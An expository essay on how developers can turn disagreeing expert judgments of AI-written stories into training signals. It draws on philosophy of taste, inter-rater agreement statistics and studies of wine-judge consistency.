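# Overseeing AI outputs in fields where expert judges disagree

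## What it means to check an output without an agreed standard

Overseeing an AI system means checking and correcting its outputs, which includes giving the verdicts developers use to train it. For a sum or a computer program, something independent of the checker determines whether a verdict is right. Fiction, wine, music and much professional work have no such standard, or none that all qualified judges accept. Suppose four experienced editors score the same AI-written short story out of ten and give it 3, 5, 8 and 8. The developer has to turn those scores into a signal that will change how the next version of the model writes.

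The mean is 6, a score that no editor gave, and the median is 6.5. The editors split evenly if the passing score is 7, but the story passes three to one if it is 5. The developer could also drop the story from the data as too contentious. Each choice loses information, and how much that matters depends on why the editors differ, which can't be determined from the scores.

### How verdicts become training signals

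In mathematics and programming, a developer can often use a rule-based checker instead of human judges to mark each answer right or wrong. Writing has no standard solution to check against, as *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on judging machine-written stories, points out. People therefore supply the verdicts, usually through an intermediary called a reward model. In the standard arrangement, described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and the developer adjusts the language model until its responses earn high scores.

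Developers often collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and says which is better. The widely used Bradley-Terry method puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when d is 1, and 95% when d is 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If people give scores instead, the developer can fit the rewards to the scores by minimising squared error. For the four editors, the single number that minimises it is their mean score, 6.

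When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual judgments behind two datasets of chatbot answers. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. (HelpSteer2's original release had left out the samples with high disagreement.) They then trained reward models on the data. One model, fitted to combined scores on a five-point scale, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they did not. Training on each annotator's label separately did not fix the problem. These were ordinary chatbot requests, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often editors disagree, but developers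 would process editors' scores the same way.

For fiction, the verdicts often come from a crowd. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) relies on a reward model trained on votes on Reddit stories. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gathers 317 million preference judgments and defines a creative task as one where the field (editors, juries, voters) decides what a product is worth, with no criteria fixed beforehand. This definition makes clear where the standard comes from, but it is less helpful when the field consists of four editors who disagree.

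Human verdicts are expensive, so developers also use AI judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) observes that laboratories increasingly use another model to judge whether their new model writes better stories. In its tests on two older open model families, every judge given further training failed a basic competence check on creativity that the base models passed. Better judges no doubt exist, but a developer who tunes an AI judge to match human verdicts still has to decide which ones to match.

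### Why the tests had an answer key

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well alone, usually with help from other AI systems. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on questions with known answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described a design called sandwiching, which uses a task at which the model beats ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people work with the model and without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. In their own experiment, the researchers used multiple-choice questions with existing labels instead of expert graders. They called this a relaxation of the design and acknowledged that it limited what they could conclude.

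Later work still scored judges against known correct answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of advising a judge on nine tasks. Each time, the judge was offered the right answer and one wrong one, and was scored against the dataset's label. The purpose of the research required this kind of scoring. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gave the goal as using language models to "correctly answer factual questions no human could otherwise answer".

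None of this carries over easily to the short story, because the experts whose judgment sandwiching relies on are the people who disagree. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related complaint about research tasks. Existing methods break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that a single human can judge each of those clearly and correctly, but experts will go on disagreeing about some of them. Yet most of the experiments they propose also need a stand-in task whose true answer somebody knows. They class writing among the tasks that are easy to supervise, because people give a reliable training signal for it. That seems right for telling competent prose from bad, but doubtful when experienced editors score the same story five points apart. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)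 describes formal work that instead treats the human's judgment as defining what is correct. This definition works with one human, but with four editors it makes 3, 5 and 8 all the correct score for the same story.

### Three situations behind the same four numbers

Sometimes judges disagree about a fact that nobody can yet establish. Four art historians asked how likely it is, out of ten, that a certain master painted an unsigned panel might too answer 3, 5, 8 and 8. The historians who answered 8 were more accurate than the one who answered 3 if the master painted it, and less accurate if a pupil did, whether or not a document ever turns up to settle the question. Agreement among the historians is evidence of who painted it, but all four could be wrong. Some questions about a short story are also factual, such as whether it copies an obscure published story or gets a surgical procedure wrong.

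Judges may instead share one standard but apply it noisily. Suppose the four editors work for the same magazine and want the same things from a story, but one read it late at night, another missed that the narrator is lying, and a third never goes above 8. An accurate score is then one close to what their shared standard would give on a careful reading. If their errors are independent and don't lean either way, averaging four scores halves the typical error of a single score. Based on the spread among these four, their average of 6 is uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the editors share, however many the developer hires.

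In other cases, the judges hold different standards, each of them defensible. The editor who gave 3 wants a plot that closes; the two who gave 8 care most about voice and will forgive a weak ending. Accuracy can still be checked here, but someone has to specify what the output should be accurate to. An editor can misapply her own standard, for instance by skipping a page. A forecast of what these editors, or the magazine's subscribers, would say about the story can be right or wrong, and so can a description of the split. "Two strongly in favour, one lukewarm, one against" describes the panel accurately, while a score of 6 on its own is misleading. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a spread of verdicts for each response, and these were clearly better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of responses that judges disagreed about from pairs they agreed about.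 AI judges do not reflect disagreement in this way by default. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found that language models gave nuanced answers to open questions on which people are divided, but tended to take a side when cast as judges or debaters.

The developer sees the same four numbers in every case, and real disagreements probably have mixed causes. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of disagreements and traced over three quarters of them partly to things such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Outright errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Asking judges for their verdicts again removes some of the doubt. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals, and had experts rescore some of the proposals about three months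 later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. (All the percentages reported for this exercise are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a small sample.) Lin and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that the experts' standards shift, though careless scoring would look much the same.

Repeating a judgment also can't show whether a consistent disagreement is an error, however much data is collected. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which judged creative writing by sampling its AI judge seven times, notes that averaging smooths out random variation in the judge's responses but leaves the disagreement that comes from real ambiguity. If the editor who gave a 3 gives the same score in each of the next two months, a bad night's sleep no longer explains it. She may have her own standard or a permanent blind spot for unreliable narrators, and either would produce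 the same scores. To call one of them an error, the developer needs some view of what makes a judgment of taste right, if anything does.

### Hume's qualified critics

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from two common-sense views that conflict. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can feel a thousand different things about a poem and all be right. Yet it seems absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, as Milton's equal. Hume looks for the standard in the judges. He thinks certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please human beings, but few people can perceive them well. A true critic needs good sense, practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice, and delicacy, which is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. The "joint verdict" of such critics is the standard of taste.

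Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if the barrel had stayed full, but harder to prove so. This is the essay's most useful point for an overseer, because it means one judge can be better than another before anyone can show it. In criticism, the role of the key is played by general principles, which Hume draws from works that have pleased people across many ages and countries. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because the key shows that the kinsmen were right about the leather and the iron, not that the wine was good.

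A developer applying Hume's method to the short story would examine the editors before looking at their scores. She would ask, for example, whether the editor who gave 3 reads much fiction of this kind, and whether that editor marks down anything written by a machine. Hume says these are questions of fact, to be argued with evidence. Even if all four editors pass, he allows two blameless sources of variation, which are individual temperament and the manners and opinions of a person's age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and for such preferences "there is no standard, by which they can be decided". So a panel of true critics can reject a hopeless story and still not agree on whether a decent one deserves 5 or 8. Hume offers no way to measure how much of a given gap in scores is blameless.

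### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), gives the panel no such authority. He distinguishes the pleasant from the beautiful. In his example, a man who calls Canary wine pleasant is happy to be corrected to "pleasant to me". But it would be laughable to call a poem "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls it beautiful demands that everyone else find it beautiful too, and faults those who do not. Still, the judgment rests on the speaker's own pleasure, so no proof can force it on anyone. If a reader takes no pleasure in a poem, neither the critics' rules nor the praise of a hundred people will change that. Kant grants that the praise may make the reader doubt his own taste, but it cannot convince him that his taste is wrong. In another of Kant's examples, a young poet believes his verses are beautiful despite what the public and his friends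 say, and changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his judgment.

The main strength of this account is that it explains why editors argue. If their scores only reported enjoyment, a 3 and an 8 could both be correct, and the editors would have nothing to argue about. Nor does the editor who gave the 3 think a headcount can settle the question, since she is outnumbered and plainly does not think she has lost. *The Critique of Judgement* treats it as a commonplace that people may rightly contend over such a question even though nobody can decide it by proofs. This is awkward for a developer who averages the scores, because averaging treats each score as a vote, and Kant denies that the claim on everyone's assent rests on collecting votes.

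Kant does allow reasons for calling a thing good, since that requires knowing what sort of thing it ought to be. An editor who asks whether a story suits the magazine's readers is judging it by a purpose. Most editorial scores presumably mix this kind of judgment with judgments of beauty. Kant explains the demand for agreement about beauty but gives no test of who has met it, and he concedes that people cannot always agree on where the demand correctly applies.

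### Faultless disagreement

Perhaps nobody is mistaken. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work and have thought about it, and each may have exactly the view she ought to have. For the editors, the proposition would have to be something like "this story is better than last month's", because a 3 and an 8 from people who use the scale differently need not contradict each other.

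The main objection is a short proof, which Kölbel sets out himself. If the proposition is true, whoever denies it believes something untrue, and if it is false, whoever affirms it does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so every disagreement contains a mistake. A realist about taste accepts this and holds that one editor is wrong even if nobody can ever find out which, as with the unsigned panel. Kölbel finds this hard to believe when both editors have read carefully and reasoned well, because a flawless method would then have led one of them to a falsehood.

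Others avoid the proof's conclusion by saying that each editor only reports a preference, so the editors do not really disagree. Kölbel replies with a case in which, on Monday, he believes that Matisse is better and also prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he thinks Monday's belief was false, though it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. If the belief and the report of the preference had the same content, they would have to be both true or both false.

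His own answer is to amend the principle about mistakes so that believing something is a mistake if it is not true from one's own perspective. Perspectives may differ on whether sardines are tasty, but not on the number of chairs in a room. Crispin Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, and argues that neither this kind of relativism nor Wright's own earlier revision of classical logic can rescue it. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, holds that the faultlessness we find in matters of taste is compatible with realism, in which case we don't need relative truth to explain it.

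Kölbel also discusses a practical worry, which he takes from the philosopher Huw Price. People talk through their disagreements because they assume someone has made a mistake, and they learn from one another by doing so. A developer who treats the 3 and the 8 as two faultless perspectives has no reason to ask the first editor what she noticed, and she may have noticed that the last page contradicts the first. But Kölbel claims only that some disagreements about taste are faultless. If an editor has forgotten half the story, her score is a mistake on his account too.

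## How agreement is measured and disagreement divided into parts

To tell a forgetful editor from one with unusual taste, the developer needs scores on several stories from the same editors and, ideally, a second score from each editor on each story. Statisticians have several measures of agreement, and the same scores can show good agreement on one and poor agreement on another. In this invented example, three editors each give six stories a score out of ten, and a story passes if it gets 7 or more.

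| Story | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 |

### Agreement on a label

Ada and Ben reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on four of the six stories, so their percentage agreement is 67%. Some of that would happen even if neither of them read a word. Each passes half the stories. If they handed out their passes at random, they would both pass a given story a quarter of the time and both fail it a quarter of the time, which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

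kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ada and Ben, kappa is (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.33. Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

The correction matters most when nearly every item gets the same label. In an example from *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of University of York teaching notes, one observer answers "yes" for 20 cases out of 100 and another answers "no" every time. They agree on 80% of cases, and kappa is 0. A third observer answers "yes" for 10 of the first observer's 20 "yes" cases and for 10 others. These two also agree on 80% of cases, but kappa is 0.37.

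Real data can be more extreme. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations for *PairPref* (2026), which tests how AI models use what they remember about a person's preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, which was also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa was 0. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a case where the raters gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

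Even good judges can have a kappa near zero in data like this. In the York notes, two observers are each right with a fixed probability and err independently. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of cases, however common the "yes" cases are. Kappa is 0.64 when half the cases are truly "yes" but only 0.25 when one in twenty is. A developer who screens out weak stories before the editors see them can therefore expect kappa to fall, even though the editors judge as well as before. In *PairPref*, the annotators had almost nothing to reject, so their verdicts give little evidence of whether they would have spotted a bad pair. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the plain percentage next to the corrected figures.

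Most reports on AI judges give only the percentage of agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and found that "85% agreement" with human experts on MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot comparisons, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Their percentage excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa presumably includes them, so the two figures probably describe different sets of comparisons.

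### Agreement on a score

Pass-or-fail verdicts discard most of the information in the editors' scores. The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. The calculation subtracts each editor's average from her or his score on every story, multiplies the two editors' differences for each story, and adds up the products. For Ada and Ben the sum is 14. Dividing by 28, the largest sum that scores with this much spread could produce, gives a correlation of 0.50.

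Cora always scores two points below Ada. Correlation subtracts each editor's own average, which removes that difference, so theirs is a perfect 1.00. But Ada passes three stories and Cora passes one. Ada's pass-or-fail verdicts match Cora's as often as they match Ben's. If Cora scored three points below Ada instead of two, she would pass nothing and their kappa would drop to 0, but their correlation would still be 1.00.

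The intraclass correlation can take severity into account. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the items. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, with a small adjustment for the number of scores. Ada's and Cora's scores each have a variance of 5.6, all of which comes from the stories because they space the stories identically. The gap between their averages adds another 2, so the intraclass correlation is 5.6 / (5.6 + 2), or 0.74. Another version leaves severity out and gives 1.00. For Ada and Ben, whose averages are equal, both versions give 0.50, because half of the variance in their scores comes from differences between stories that they both see.

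| Measure | Ada and Ben | Ada and Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement (pass or fail) | 67% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa (pass or fail) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, counting severity | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Intraclass correlation, ignoring severity | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguishes six forms of the intraclass correlation and gives rules for choosing among them, so a report that doesn't name the form is hard to interpret. The right choice depends on what the scores are for. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that a judge's severity matters a good deal to someone who applies a cut-off but hardly at all to someone who only wants the highest-ranked items.

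Kappa also has a version for ordered scales, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and whoever uses it must choose how much more. In the York notes, a family doctor and a health visitor rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 when every disagreement counted the same, 0.23 when the penalty was proportional to the distance between the ratings, and 0.35 when it was proportional to the square of the distance. The notes recommend choosing the weights in advance, and add that most people probably use their software's default.

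Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It compares how much judges disagree on the same items with how much they would disagree if all their scores were shuffled among the items. Alpha is 1 if the judges never disagree and 0 if they disagree as much as the shuffled scores would. It works for any number of judges, for labels or scores, and when some judges have skipped some items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha because annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and not every annotator saw every pair. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Like kappa, alpha can be low just because most items get the same label.

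### The parts of a score

None of these measures can explain why Ben gave story C a 9 when Ada gave it a 5. To get closer to an explanation, researchers treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item quality + judge severity + private taste + occasion noise

Item quality is how far above or below the other items judges in general place an item. Severity is a judge's tendency to score everything low or high. Private taste is a judge's stable liking or dislike for a particular item beyond what the item's quality and the judge's severity would predict. Occasion noise is the part of a score that would change if the same judge scored the same item again. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes this noise by treating a single rating as a random draw from the range of answers a person might have given. If these four parts are unrelated, the variance of the scores is the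 sum of the variances of the parts.

With one score per editor per story, private taste and occasion noise are impossible to separate. Ben may love story C, or he may have read it on a good day. AI judges present the same problem. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) divides the variance of its ratings into 31 components, covering the patient, the model, the wording of the prompt and their combinations. It has only one rating for each full combination, so its last component is mixed with noise. Separating the noise requires a second round of scoring.

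Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, ran such a second round. They had 95 women, most of them psychology students, rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and then do it again a week later. Among those whom they told to follow their own taste, the variance divided like this:

| Source of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
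|---|---|---|
| Item quality as all judges see it | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Judge severity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Occasion noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |

These students were not art experts, so the percentages may not carry over to curators or editors. The method does carry over, and it links the division to two simpler numbers. Suppose severity is out of the picture and the judges are alike in how much their scores vary. Two judges' scores for the same item then have only one part in common, the item's shared quality. One judge's two scores for the same item have both the shared quality and that judge's private taste in common. The correlations follow directly:

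agreement = shared / (shared + private + noise)

repeatability = (shared + private) / (shared + private + noise)

The art and face data allow a check. The variances in the table predict an agreement of 0.19 and a repeatability of 0.73 for art, and 0.50 and 0.79 for faces. Leder and colleagues report average correlations between pairs of judges of about 0.20 for art and between 0.48 and 0.58 for faces, with repeatabilities of 0.71 and 0.80. (Their figures also cover a group whom they told to rate by other people's taste, so an exact match would be a coincidence.)

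Similar judges can't agree with one another more closely than they agree with themselves, so Kramer and colleagues use repeatability, which is how closely a judge's repeated ratings match, as an upper limit on agreement. When their students rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, agreement was 0.79 and repeatability was 0.87, which leaves little room for private taste. For how dominant the faces looked, agreement was 0.37 and repeatability was 0.62.

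### A worked example from wine

Across studies of wine judges, repeatability averages about 0.50 and agreement about 0.34. If we remove differences in severity and in how widely judges spread their scores, and the judges are alike in variance, we can divide the remaining variance into a shared part of 0.34, private taste of 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, and occasion noise of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

If these judges' scores typically vary by 2 points either side of the average, two judges scoring the same wine would typically differ by about 2.3 points, and one judge scoring it twice would differ from herself by 2.0. Occasion noise accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement between judges (0.50 out of 0.66, measured in squared points). Most of the gap between two judges would therefore appear even if a single judge had tasted the wine twice, but someone who saw only that gap might mistake it for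 a difference in taste.

The average repeatability of 0.50 and the average agreement of 0.34 come from different sets of studies, whose wines, scales and judges may not be alike. Private taste is the difference between the two averages, so any mismatch between the sets of studies shifts it by the full amount. If the judges in the agreement studies really had a repeatability of 0.60, private taste would be 0.26. With a repeatability of 0.40, it would be 0.06. The split between private taste and noise is therefore uncertain, though the estimate of the shared part is fairly secure.

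Even with a single set of judges, the division depends on judges scoring afresh the second time. A judge who remembers her first score and repeats it makes her taste look more stable than it is. A judge whose taste changes between sittings, as Lin and colleagues suspected of their business experts, adds to occasion noise even if she scored carefully both times.

Agreement also depends on which items are judged. A panel that agrees well on unsorted submissions may agree poorly on the shortlist. If a developer halved the shared variance by removing the worst wines, the same judges would show an agreement of about 0.20 instead of 0.34, and a repeatability of about 0.40 instead of 0.50. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set of pictures because a uniform one could exaggerate the role of private taste.

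Some researchers square the correlation between judges to estimate how much they share, which would turn 0.34 into 12%. Kramer and colleagues did this for the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces and got 37%, whereas dividing the variance put the shared part at 69% of stable taste. Squaring measures how well one judge's noisy scores predict another's, but it is wrong for the wine split because the correlation between two similar judges is already the shared fraction of the variance.

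Verdicts used for AI training also contain occasion noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called one answer much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 when they had called it slightly better. The researchers built and tested their reward model using only the strong preferences, which removes some noise but also removes the close calls, where personal taste may well matter most.

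### Hönekopp's argument and the beholder index

Research on facial attractiveness provides a warning about reading shared taste into a statistic. For years, studies reported high values of Cronbach's alpha, which is a different measure from Krippendorff's, and experts concluded that people largely share one standard of beauty. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that they had misunderstood the number. Cronbach's alpha describes how reliable the average rating of a whole group is. When judges are alike in variance, it depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between pairs of them, r:

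alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For any positive r, alpha rises towards 1 as the group grows. Kramer and colleagues repeat one of Hönekopp's illustrations, in which 80 judges whose ratings correlate at just 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. The abstract art study shows the same effect in real data, with an alpha of 0.92 and an average correlation between judges of about 0.20. The 0.92 indicates that another group of similar students would give the same paintings much the same average ratings, but it is no evidence that any two of the students like the same paintings.

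Hönekopp also pointed out that the data these studies usually reported could not settle the matter because they did not include repeated ratings. In three experiments with repeated ratings, private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. According to Kramer and colleagues, this held even where alpha was 0.95.

His measure, the beholder index, is the private share of stable taste:

beholder index = private / (private + shared)

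An index of 0 means that judges' stable preferences are entirely shared, and 1 means that they are entirely private. The index is 0.74 for the abstract art, 0.36 for the faces and, using the figures above, 0.16 / 0.50, or 0.32, for wine. It excludes occasion noise, so it can be low even when judges are very erratic. In these figures, wine judging has a slightly lower index than face rating but much more noise.

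Hönekopp proposed a second version that adds judge severity to the private part, and so to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. This raises the index to 0.79 for art and 0.44 for faces. The choice between the versions depends on why a judge scores everything low. Cora may enjoy the stories less than Ada does, which is a fact about her taste, or she may think that a 7 is high praise. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people describe the effects of artworks, sets out both readings and takes no firm position on which index is better. Scores alone can't show which reading is right, but the editors' behaviour might. For instance, if Cora also gives up on more stories halfway through, that would suggest she enjoys them less.

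### What these numbers imply about accuracy

When a question has a correct answer, a judge's repeatability limits how accurate the judge can be. Each score can be treated as a stable part, which would recur if the judge scored the same item again, plus occasion noise, which is unrelated to the truth. Because of this noise, even if the stable part is perfectly correlated with the truth, the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth can be no higher than the square root of the judge's repeatability. For a repeatability of 0.50, the limit is 0.71. The limit is higher than the repeatability because comparing two of a judge's scores brings in noise twice, while comparing a score with the truth brings it in once. This limit applies to single scores, and averaging several can raise it.

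Yes-or-no choices have a similar limit. If people repeat about 74% of their strong preferences, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, then no method can predict those choices correctly more than about 85% of the time. The reward model in that work was right 72.8% of the time, which is a good deal better when the maximum is 85% rather than 100%. The 85% figure is rough because it is based on 46 repeated comparisons.

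Agreement among judges limits their average accuracy, because judgments that all correlate closely with the truth must also correlate with one another. In a large pool of judges, the average correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of the average correlation between judges. If that agreement is 0.34, the limit is 0.58. An exceptional judge can exceed this limit, but her accuracy is still limited by how consistently she repeats her own judgments.

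These are ceilings, and a judge can fall anywhere below them. A judge who always prefers whichever answer appears first is perfectly repeatable but useless. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in two of their AI judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had repeatabilities above 0.95, so repeating the test would have made them look more dependable. But when the researchers showed every pair in both orders, so that a fair judge would choose each position half the time, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

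High agreement does not prove accuracy either. Kramer and colleagues note that people tend to agree about which strangers look trustworthy, despite limited evidence that they are right. The variance division counts a shared mistake of this kind as item quality, because the calculation does not separate a merit that all the judges notice from a prejudice that they all hold. It can also misclassify an accurate minority view. If Ben is the only editor who noticed that the narrator of story C is lying, and that the story is much cleverer than it seems, his 9 still counts as private taste.

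## How far wine judges agree with themselves and each other

Wine judges are easier to test for consistency than editors, who may remember a story they have already scored. An organiser can pour wine from the same bottle into several of a judge's thirty glasses without telling her. If she scores those glasses differently, the difference must come from her or the tasting conditions.

### The same bottle, served three times

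Robert Hodgson, who taught statistics and owns a winery, began studying wine competitions after his own wines won medals at some and nothing at others. For *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), he tested between 65 and 70 judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, which included hidden sets of three samples from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group, while another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from Bronze to Gold.

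The test that 10% of the judges passed was demanding. If a judge's settled opinion puts a wine exactly on the line between Silver and Gold, her three scores will all fall on the same side only a quarter of the time, however small her occasion noise is. So the other 90% were not necessarily guessing. Swings from Bronze to Gold are harder to excuse, because the two scores have to be on opposite sides of the whole Silver range. On the scale of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), which sets rules for many competitions, such a swing takes more than five points.

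Hodgson also checked whether anything other than the wines, such as which judge gave the score, influenced each panel's scores. Only about half the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

In *Observations on Wine Judging*, Pucilowski (2019), the State Fair's former chief judge, writes that after eight to ten years of testing judges in person, he tells them they are "NOT that consistent", and includes himself. The Fair used to require new judges to pass a tasting exam but has since dropped it. He explains that the exam measured only consistency, and he doubts whether anyone could test who is a good judge.

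*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) uses a much larger set of results from Australia, covering 15 years of scores from 571 people on an advanced tasting course. Three quarters were professional winemakers, and most of the others were traders or researchers. They scored wines out of 20, and they knew they were being tested for consistency but not which wines were repeated. Repeatability averaged 0.45 for reds and 0.35 for whites. It was statistically significant for two thirds of the tasters on reds, but for only half on whites.

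A taster can look consistent by giving nearly every wine a 15 or a 16. Gawel and Godden checked for this and found that most of the consistent tasters did separate the wines. They suspect that tasters were more consistent with reds because they used depth of colour as a cue, and colour looks the same both times. Using colour isn't necessarily a fault, since its intensity goes with flavour in red wine, but the higher consistency for reds may come partly from sight.

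These correlations are easier to grasp as pairwise comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a repeatability of 0.50 who compares the same two randomly chosen wines twice will prefer the same one about 67% of the time. With a repeatability of 0.35, that falls to 61%, and guessing would give 50%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated 68% of their choices, so wine judges may not be unusually inconsistent by the standards of AI training data.

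### Agreement at the Paris tasting

In 1976, nine French judges tasted French and Californian wines blind in Paris and put a Californian wine first among both the reds and the whites. The result made California's reputation, but the judges did not agree closely. The intraclass correlation of their scores was 0.22 for the reds and 0.36 for the whites.

In *Wine Stars & Bars* (2025), Jeff Bodington, a consultant who has published widely on wine ratings, gives the correlation between every pair of tasters' scores for the ten white wines. The 55 correlations average 0.44, or 0.54 without the two organisers, who scored the wines but never intended their scores to count. These correlations ignore differences in how harshly tasters score, so they can be higher than the intraclass correlation.

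The correlations behind this average vary widely. Some pairs hardly agreed, and four of the correlations are negative. Two of the French judges correlate at 1.00 to two decimal places, and a third correlates with each of them at more than 0.90. Such high agreement is surprising because repeatability normally sets an upper limit on agreement, and no group of wine judges has a repeatability anywhere near 1. With only ten wines, luck could explain part of it. Bodington mentions a report that the judges discussed the wines while scoring them, which would be a simpler explanation. If they did, some of the agreement at Paris came from conversation, and independent judges would have agreed less.

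### Gold at one competition and nothing at another

*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) compared whole competitions, using results for 4,167 wines. The average correlation between two competitions was 0.11. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 1,142 won at least one Gold, and 957 of those received no award from at least one other competition. The number of Golds that wines won was about what it would be if winning Gold at one competition were unrelated to winning it at another.

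The figure of 957 is less remarkable than it seems, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances both to succeed and to fail. If each competition awarded Gold to a random 12% of its entries, 47% of the wines that entered five competitions would win at least one Gold, the same share as among Hodgson's 2,440 wines. The correlation of 0.11 is better evidence of disagreement because it doesn't depend on how many competitions a wine enters.

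The correlation of 0.11 is also lower than the judges' inconsistency can easily explain. If single judges agree at 0.34, the formula for Cronbach's alpha implies that the average scores of two panels of four should correlate at about 0.67. Medals are coarser than scores, which would lower the correlation, but hardly to 0.11. Hodgson suggested in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* that either wineries send uneven samples to different competitions or the judges are unreliable. Uneven samples can't explain the State Fair results, since the triplicates came from one bottle. They could explain part of the disagreement between competitions, and so could differences in what each competition rewards.

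Cut-offs certainly differ. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, set out the rules of five large international competitions, which would treat the same score as follows:

| Competition | Entries that win a medal | Medal for 86 points | Medal for 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | Bronze | Silver |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | Silver | Gold |
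| International Wine Challenge | 71% | Bronze | Silver |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | Silver | Gold |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | Silver | Gold |

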